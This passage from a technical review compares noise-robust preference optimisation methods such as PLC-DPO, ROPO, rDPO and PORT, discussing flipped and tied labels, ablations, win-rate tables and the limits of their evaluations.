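The confidence gate C is zero when the three routing weights are equal and one when a single state has all the weight. The setting γ stays at zero during a warm-up (7% of training in the main experiments) and then rises to a maximum of 0.85.

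In an invented example, a pair has a margin of −0.3, the running mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.25. The starting weights are 0.6 for clean, 0.2 for flipped and 0.2 for tied. Both temperatures and κ are 1, and γ is 0.85.

| Quantity | Clean | Flipped | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at z = −2 | −2.51 | 0.39 | −3.61 |
| Routing weight q | 5% | 93% | 2% |
| Loss | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

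The gate C is 0.90, so the corrected loss gets 76% of the weight. PLC-DPO therefore pushes the margin down with a force of 0.14, whereas DPO would push it up with a force of 0.57. During the warm-up, PLC-DPO would have applied the full DPO push to the same pair.

A high flip weight does not always reverse the update. If the running mean were 0.5 and the standard deviation 1, a margin of −1.5 would also give z = −2 and the same routing weights, but the net force on the margin would be 0.11 upwards. This is because the reversed loss pushes only weakly when the margin is well below zero, while the remaining share of the DPO loss pushes hard in the recorded direction. PLC-DPO reverses updates most easily when margins are small, as they may be in Cho and colleagues' experiments, which use β = 0.01.

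Standardising also affects ties. Because z measures distance from the average margin, a pair with a margin of zero has z = −0.8 in the first example. Its routing weights are 34% clean, 55% flipped and 11% tied, although the model has no preference between the responses.

Cho and colleagues' data show a similar pattern. They mixed pairs with equal scores into UltraFeedback and scored all the pairs with a model trained on the original data. The average flip weight was 0.19 for the equal-score pairs and 0.13 for the rest, while the average tie weight was 0.094 for the equal-score pairs and 0.084 for the rest. The flip weight was slightly better at identifying the equal-score pairs, with an AUROC of 0.66 compared with 0.62 for the tie weight.

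PLC-DPO still handled such pairs better than DPO, and its lead grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points as their share of the training data rose from zero to 30%. The tie weight also rose with human disagreement, but only slightly. On MultiPref, it averaged 0.081 for pairs with unanimous raters and 0.100 for pairs that raters most often called ties.

### Which parts of PLC-DPO matter

Cho and colleagues removed parts of the method and retrained Qwen2.5-1.5B. The figures are average win rates against DPO on four benchmarks.

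| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 58.97% |
| Without the tie state | 57.56% |
| Without standardised margins | 57.52% |
| Lower weight on uncertain pairs, no correction | 53.42% |
| Without the flip state | 51.62% |
| Without warm-up and gate | 48.93% |

Reversing labels accounts for most of the gain, but reversing them too early or too confidently removes it. The tie state contributes little on this data. The averages cover only the four benchmarks where the full method showed the clearest trend, so they probably overstate the differences.

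The last row reports a run with two safeguards removed. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, PLC-DPO without a warm-up still won 57.9% of comparisons with DPO, close to the 58.3% it won with the default settings. With a 15% warm-up, it won 64.4%. The gate may therefore matter more than the warm-up, or the larger model's early margins may be more reliable.

### When a model checks its own labels

Every method that relies on the model's own margin can mistake a correct label on a difficult pair for a flipped label on an easy one, because both can produce the same negative margin. If the method reverses the correct label, training pushes the margin further down, which makes the original label look even more clearly wrong at the next step.

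The margin is informative for only part of a training run. Before the first update, all margins are zero. Much later, a model that has memorised its data fits the flipped labels too. A useful check must happen between these points or use a model that has not trained on the pair.

PLC-DPO has several safeguards besides the warm-up and gate. The reference model stays fixed, so the starting point for the margins does not drift during training. The method also treats the routing weights as constants when calculating the gradient, so the model cannot lower its loss simply by reclassifying a pair. A wrong classification can still influence the next one.

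To test for self-confirmation, Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels. The average flip weight was 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the others, with an AUROC of 0.73. Only 1.9% of the total correction occurred in the first fifth of training. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.73, although the average win rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6%. If early mistakes had determined later routing, a longer warm-up should have improved detection of flipped pairs more.

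On 8,000 held-out pairs without added flips, an outside reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels, and the flip weight predicted these disagreements with an AUROC of 0.78. This suggests that the routing does more than repeat the model's own mistakes. However, the same reward model judged most of the win-rate tests, so it is not an independent check on those results.

A less favourable result comes from a test in which Cho and colleagues aimed the flips at hard pairs:

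| Share flipped | Flip weight on flipped pairs | Flip weight on other pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

At a 5% flip rate, detection was worse than guessing, because PLC-DPO rated the unchanged labels as more likely to be wrong than the flipped ones. The model probably already favoured the wrong response in many of the flipped pairs, so flipping the label made it agree with the model. The flip weight does rise with the flip rate, as Cho and colleagues emphasise, but the table also shows that the method can miss errors in pairs where the model ranks the responses wrongly.

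A model cannot use its margins to detect a bias that it shares with the labels. If both favour long answers, a pair that marks a padded wrong answer as preferred will look correctly labelled. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this limit for errors shared by the trained and reference models. PerpCorrect's 50 trusted pairs provide outside evidence, but so few pairs may not cover every kind of error.

### The disagreement over hard pairs

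Some researchers want to train harder on pairs that look suspicious. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues study pairs where the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. They argue that DPO stops learning from such pairs too soon.

Let Δ be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, so that DPO's margin is β(Δ_model − Δ_ref). Suppose Δ_ref is −40, which can easily happen when the preferred response is much longer. If training raises Δ_model to −10, the margin at β = 0.1 is 3 and the pair's weight in the gradient falls to 0.05. DPO therefore does little more to correct the pair, even though the model still assigns a much higher probability to the rejected response.

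Yuan and colleagues replace Δ_ref with zero whenever it is negative and use the ordinary DPO loss for other pairs. In the example, the margin becomes −1 and the weight 0.73, so training continues to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. They report higher win rates than DPO's, which suggests that many pairs with negative Δ_ref contain useful information that DPO doesn't fully learn.

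RAPPO responds to a similar concern about reference models that fit human preferences poorly, but it drops the hardest pairs. Yuan and colleagues select pairs by the reference model's ordering and RAPPO selects them by difficulty, so the two methods may pick different pairs. When both pick the same pair, whether to strengthen or drop it depends on whether its label is correct. A good reference model tends to favour the better response, so flipping a label often creates a pair that Yuan and colleagues would strengthen. If the reference model is wrong and the label is right, dropping the pair removes a needed correction.

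Low quality is different from difficulty. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tests whether a model can learn from two responses that are both worse than its own. Its experiments used DPO to train the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model on pairs with preferred responses from 3-billion-parameter models and even weaker rejected responses. With preferred responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the trained model scored on average 0.4 points higher than with Tülu 3's original preference data, which used much stronger models.

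Preferred responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also raised Tülu's accuracy on GSM8K by 5.5 points, although Llama was worse than Tülu at these problems. DPO can learn from the direction of the difference between two responses, so the preferred one need not be good enough to imitate. The Olmo 3 pairs rely on the same idea, matching a large model's responses with a small model's.

A filter that removes pairs only because both responses are poor would discard useful data, since one response may still be clearly better, such as when it has one factual error and the other has five. This matters for datasets such as HH-RLHF, where relabellers often called both responses bad. In other pairs the two responses are equally bad, and the model can learn little of use from the label.

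## How the remedies compare when tested together

Several papers from 2026 compare many of the remedies on the same data. Their rankings often conflict, and differences in labels, settings and judges may explain much of this.

### The 57 combinations in the PLC-DPO study

Cho and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on four datasets, using DPO and six noise-aware methods. Every run lasted one epoch with β = 0.01 and used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, compared each method's answers with those of DPO trained on the same data. The comparison covered 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, with up to seven benchmarks per model. The table gives average win rates, where 50% means a tie with DPO.

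| Method | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar | ORPO-mix | Mean of all 57 | Worst of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 60.5 | 41.2 |
| rDPO | 45.4 | 78.9 | 49.2 | 48.1 | 55.5 | 36.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2 | 52.7 | 48.5 | 49.2 | 50.3 | 37.6 |
| γ-PO (larger targets for clearer pairs) | 49.6 | 51.2 | 48.7 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 42.5 |
| RE-PO | 48.0 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 49.2 | 36.5 |
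| ROPO | 59.6 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 48.9 | 46.7 | 12.7 |

The means depend heavily on HH-Golden. Without its 15 combinations, PLC-DPO averages 55.6%, ROPO 49.5% and rDPO 47.1%, so rDPO drops from second place to last. Because HH-Golden's preferred responses were upgraded, most of its labels are probably correct and easy to learn. A method that fits the labels more aggressively than DPO could therefore do well there even if it doesn't tolerate noise.

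It is also unclear which loss "rDPO" refers to. The paper's baseline list cites Ryan Park and colleagues, who proposed a length penalty, while other passages cite the robust loss of Chowdhury and colleagues. The appendix gives neither the formula nor an assumed flip rate. The rDPO scores are therefore not evidence for or against either method.

ROPO did well on UltraFeedback despite its low mean. It about matched PLC-DPO there on Llama (60.4% against 59.8%) and Mistral (59.1% against 59.2%), and trailed it by four points on Qwen. ROPO did very badly on Nectar, perhaps because one fixed recipe did not suit all four datasets.

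### Injected flips and ties

Cho and colleagues trained the small Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback for their main test of flipped labels. The win rates below are on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark, against a model trained with DPO on the original labels.

| Method | No added flips | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |
| ROPO | 58.8 | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
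| RE-PO | 61.3 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 53.1 | 51.3 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
| γ-PO | 52.5 | 51.9 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 31.3 |
| rDPO | 54.4 | 49.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |

PLC-DPO and ROPO both scored higher with 20% of labels flipped than with 10%. More wrong labels are unlikely to have helped, so the increase is probably sampling error. With 80 prompts, each prompt is worth 1.25 points and the margin of error is about ten points. The results support a gap between these two methods and the other four at high flip rates, but they do not show which of the two is better. The test also did not include a DPO model trained on the flipped labels, so it does not show how much the flipped labels would have lowered DPO's score.

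A second test used Qwen2.5-7B on Nectar and ORPO-mix. Each method was scored against DPO trained on the same labels, and the scores were averaged over three benchmarks. With 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO scored 72.3% on Nectar and 69.5% on ORPO-mix, while ROPO scored 69.3% and 68.7%. With 20% flipped, the two methods tied on Nectar and ROPO led on ORPO-mix. Because DPO also trained on the flipped labels, PLC-DPO's rise from 50.0% on clean Nectar to 72.3% may reflect DPO getting worse more than PLC-DPO getting better.

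The same applies to PLC-DPO's growing lead over DPO in the test with equal-score pairs. The only other method tested there was RE-PO, which rose from 46.8% with no added ties to 51.6% with 30% added ties. Cho and colleagues did not test a loss designed for ties, or simply give the equal-score pairs a soft label of 0.5.

### A second judge, new seeds and unequal tuning

Cho and colleagues checked some Qwen2.5-7B results using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. On 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, PLC-DPO led ROPO by 0.25 points, or half a win, compared with 2.4 points when the reward model judged the full benchmark. On Vicuna, PLC-DPO still led by six points, but its win rate against DPO was 61.3%, compared with 76.9% under the reward model.

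Three methods were also retrained with three random seeds, and all the models were compared with one fixed DPO model. DPO averaged 41.3% on Vicuna. If that average includes the fixed model at 50% against itself, the other two runs averaged about 37%, so changing only the seed lowered the score by about 13 points. PLC-DPO and ROPO were within about one point of each other on AlpacaEval 2 and UltraFeedback.

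Results also depend on the settings used for each method. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), who developed RE-PO, report that it beats DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In Cho and colleagues' runs with the same two models, RE-PO won only 47.3% and 49.0% of comparisons with DPO on that benchmark. Cho and colleagues took the rival methods' settings from published papers and code, but defined three presets for PLC-DPO and tried 24 further configurations of it. Results for those 24 configurations ranged from 52.9% to 64.4%, a wider spread than many of the gaps between methods.

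### PORT and its token weights

PORT looks for errors within responses. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, argue that a rejected response can contain good passages and a preferred one can contain mistakes. Their method multiplies the difference in log-ratios at token position t by

w_t = γ · exp(−ρ · (F_l,t − F_w,t)).

Here F_w,t and F_l,t are the percentile ranks, between 0 and 1, of the probabilities the model assigns to the t-th token of the preferred and rejected responses, compared with all tokens in the batch. A position gets less weight if the rejected token ranks far above the preferred one, which Zhu and colleagues treat as a sign of a wrong label.

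The justification for the weighting is loose in places. In theory, the weight should depend on the flip probability and the size of a gradient, but the rank difference had a correlation of 0.45 with a measure of these, so it explains about a fifth of the variation in that measure. Tokens at the same position also rarely correspond once the two responses have diverged.

The default settings also complicate the comparison. With γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3, every weight lies between 1.11 and 2.02, so PORT acts partly like DPO with β between 0.11 and 0.20, while the DPO baseline used β = 0.1. Some of the gain could come from this larger effective β, and a DPO run at β = 0.15 would help test that.

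Zhu and colleagues tested ten methods on AlpacaFarm, an instruction dataset, with 30% of labels flipped and three seeds. With Llama-2-7B, PORT won 67.6% of comparisons against the starting model. SamS, which chooses the pairs to train on in each batch, won 64.8%, and DPO won 56.8%. With Qwen3-4B, SamS and PORT were nearly level, at 53.8% and 53.6%.

Their safety tests are weaker evidence. Each method answered the same 100 prompts after training on Anthropic's harmlessness data, and a classifier counted the safe responses:

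| Method | 20% random flips | 40% random flips | 40% errors, mostly on close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45 | 38 | 38 |
| cDPO | 50 | 43 | 40 |
| rDPO | 51 | 44 | 40 |
| Dr. DPO | 52 | 48 | 44 |
| PORT | 56 | 53 | 49 |

The advantage of rDPO over DPO shrinks from six responses to two when errors fall mostly on close pairs. This is consistent with rDPO's assumption that every pair has the same flip rate, but differences of a few responses in 100 could easily be chance. Zhu and colleagues also report GPT-4 win rates for these tests. Across all 30 results with random flips, the win rate is a linear function of the safety rate to within about a quarter of a percentage point. Separate judgements of 100 responses would normally deviate from a line by much more, so the win rates add little independent evidence.

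### Where the set-ups nearly match

Qu and colleagues tested meta-reweighted DPO, in which a small network learns a weight for each pair, with Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. GPT-5.1 judged each method's responses against DPO's on 800 prompts. The table shows their results with 30% random flips alongside those of Zhu and colleagues for the same base model and flip rate. The AlpacaFarm column gives each method's win rate against the starting model minus DPO's win rate against the same model. The other columns give wins minus losses against DPO, in percentage points. Because these measures differ, only the signs and rankings are comparable across the table.

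| Method | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries | Anthropic's dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | +3.7 | −24 | −21 |
| IPO | +0.6 | −29 | −23 |
| rDPO | +5.3 | +41 | +33 |
| Dr. DPO | +4.8 | +52 | +44 |
| The paper's own method | +10.8 | +53 | +61 |

rDPO and Dr. DPO ranked above DPO in both studies, and IPO showed no clear benefit in either. The results for cDPO differed. On the summaries, over half of the comparisons between cDPO and DPO were ties, so cDPO may have changed the model too little in one epoch. A larger learning rate might have produced a different result.

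Qu and colleagues' method ranks first in every column, but its lead over existing methods is sometimes small. On the dialogues with 40% of labels flipped, it led Dr. DPO by 0.4 points, and its network gave correct labels almost the same average weight (0.52) as flipped ones (0.50). In some tests with 20% or 30% of labels flipped, a fixed weight of σ(m), with no network, did about as well as the learned weights.

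Tuning also affected the ranking. The method excludes predictions below a confidence threshold when it trains the network. On summaries with 20% of preference labels flipped, raising this threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 lowered its result from +48 to +34, below Dr. DPO's +44.

### An outside comparison of DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) compared four losses developed by other researchers: DPO, IPO, KTO, which learns from single responses marked as good or bad, and CPO, which drops the reference model and adds a supervised term. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, on 500 labelled pairs and used it to label up to 50,000 other pairs. The probe matched the original labels about 60% of the time on Anthropic's dialogues and UltraFeedback,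 and 75–80% of the time on Nectar. Unlike randomly flipped labels, the probe's errors depend on the text.

Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that IPO tolerates noisy labels and DPO does not. However, each of their tests compares one loss trained on probe labels with the same loss trained on other labels, so the results do not rank IPO against DPO. Llama-3.2-1B on Nectar illustrates the difficulty:

| Probe labels compared with | DPO wins / losses | IPO wins / losses |
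|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 28% / 63% | 73% / 1% |
| Random labels | 42% / 39% | 12% / 69% |

Better labels gave better output with DPO, but with IPO, random labels worked best and the original labels worst. Random labels also beat probe labels in all ten IPO tests on Nectar and UltraFeedback. IPO training probably damaged these models at the chosen settings, with random labels doing the least damage because their updates partly cancelled out. If so, IPO's apparent tolerance of noise is not an advantage.

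The results for label smoothing are similarly ambiguous. With Qwen3-0.6B, raising smoothing from 0 to 0.4 cut the share of comparisons that the probe-labelled DPO model lost to the original-label model from 63% to 33%. But its wins rose only from 17% to 25%, while ties more than doubled. At 0.4, the training loss stops falling once the margin exceeds 0.41, so the model may simply have changed less during training.

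One result fits the theory well. On Anthropic's dialogues, DPO with 50,000 probe-labelled pairs beat DPO with 1,000 original labels in four of five models and lost to DPO with 2,500 in all five. A flip rate of 40% should make 50,000 labels worth about 50,000 × (1 − 0.8)², or 2,000. The match may be partly luck, because the formula assumes random flips.

Four people also judged 250 pairs of responses. Their verdicts differed from the automatic judge's on IPO with Llama-3.2-3B, although Galatolo and Beloucif describe the two as agreeing in direction. People preferred the model trained on probe labels to the one trained on original labels by 76% to 19%, whereas the automatic judge preferred the latter by 45% to 34%. The two also favoured opposite models in the comparison with random labels. People judged only about 40 pairs per comparison.

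### Systematic errors and longer training

Unlike most of the language tests, one medical imaging study had a known correct answer for every pair. In *Region-Normalized DPO for Medical Image Segmentation under Noisy Judges*, Kalisch, Seibold and colleagues (2026) trained models to outline organs. A judge model ranked candidate outlines by their overlap with its own prediction, so it repeated its mistakes across many pairs.

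The table gives results on heart scans for a weak starting model, averaged over three draws of the labelled data. Each score is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by their combined area. The best-checkpoint scores come from test images and the later averages come from validation images, so small differences between the two columns mean little.

| Labels and method | Best checkpoint | Average over final epochs |
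|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.573 | – |
| Weak judge, DPO | 0.601 | 0.482 |
| Weak judge, rDPO | 0.596 | 0.491 |
| Weak judge, IPO | 0.605 | 0.517 |
| Weak judge, region-normalised DPO | 0.633 | 0.581 |
| Correct labels, DPO | 0.728 | 0.731 |

DPO with the weak judge first improved the model, then made it worse than at the start. With correct labels, the model did not decline this way. The correction for random flips made almost no difference, as expected when errors follow a pattern. Region-normalised DPO, which averages over only the area where two outlines differ, helped more. The candidates came from the current model throughout training, which may have prevented the over-optimisation that occurs in offline language training even with correct labels.

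Cho and colleagues found a similar decline in language models by evaluating checkpoints saved during training on HH-RLHF. Every method eventually got worse, but PLC-DPO did so later than the others. After 45% of training, its win rate on prompts like those in the dataset was 87.8%, compared with 62.0–73.8% for the other methods. Comparing only the final checkpoints would not show this difference in timing.

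### What a win rate leaves out

A win rate can miss several of the failures. Cho and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Two models with the same top answer would receive the same score even if one gave it 99% probability and the other 40%, so the test cannot detect a loss of variety. A win rate also does not show whether preferred responses lost probability.

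Degenerate output can also raise a model's safety rate. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks how to take their sister for a walk by a river and push her in. The PORT model replies with a long, unrelated account of Mother's Day, including a winery and ice cream. The classifier correctly marks this as harmless, but the model has neither refused nor answered the question.

Most of these experiments also trained for one epoch, and several used LoRA on models of at most 14 billion parameters. Short runs with few trainable parameters make it harder for a model to memorise individual labels. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because rDPO and cDPO differ most on isolated pairs that a model can memorise.

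### A test that separates the four failures

A better test would start with pairs whose true order is known, such as mathematics solutions with checkable answers, plus open-ended prompts with labels from many raters. Researchers would train every method on four versions of the data: correct labels, labels flipped at random, labels flipped to favour the longer response, and some pairs replaced with ties. Each method would get the same tuning budget, and some runs would train all the weights for several epochs.

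| Failure | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Fitting wrong or weak labels | Margins on flipped and tied training pairs, and on new pairs of the same kind |
| Losing probability on preferred responses | Log-probabilities of the truly better responses and of their rewordings |
| Concentrating on a few outputs | Distinct answers and repeated phrases in 20 samples per prompt |
| Getting worse with further training | True quality at many checkpoints, plotted against KL divergence |

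A model that favours the wrong response only on flipped training pairs has memorised those labels. If it also favours the wrong response on new pairs, it has learned the error as a general rule. If probability or quality falls even when the labels are correct, something other than label errors must be the cause. A run with fresh responses but the same labeller would show how much poor coverage contributes. Graders would also need to read samples of the responses that gained probability to tell whether the displacement was benign or catastrophic.

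About 1,070 prompts would reduce the margin of error on a win rate to three percentage points. Testing six methods on four versions of the data with three seeds each would require 72 runs. Cho and colleagues needed about eight hours on two A6000 GPUs to train a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA, so all 72 runs with LoRA would take about 24 days on the same hardware, excluding hyperparameter tuning.
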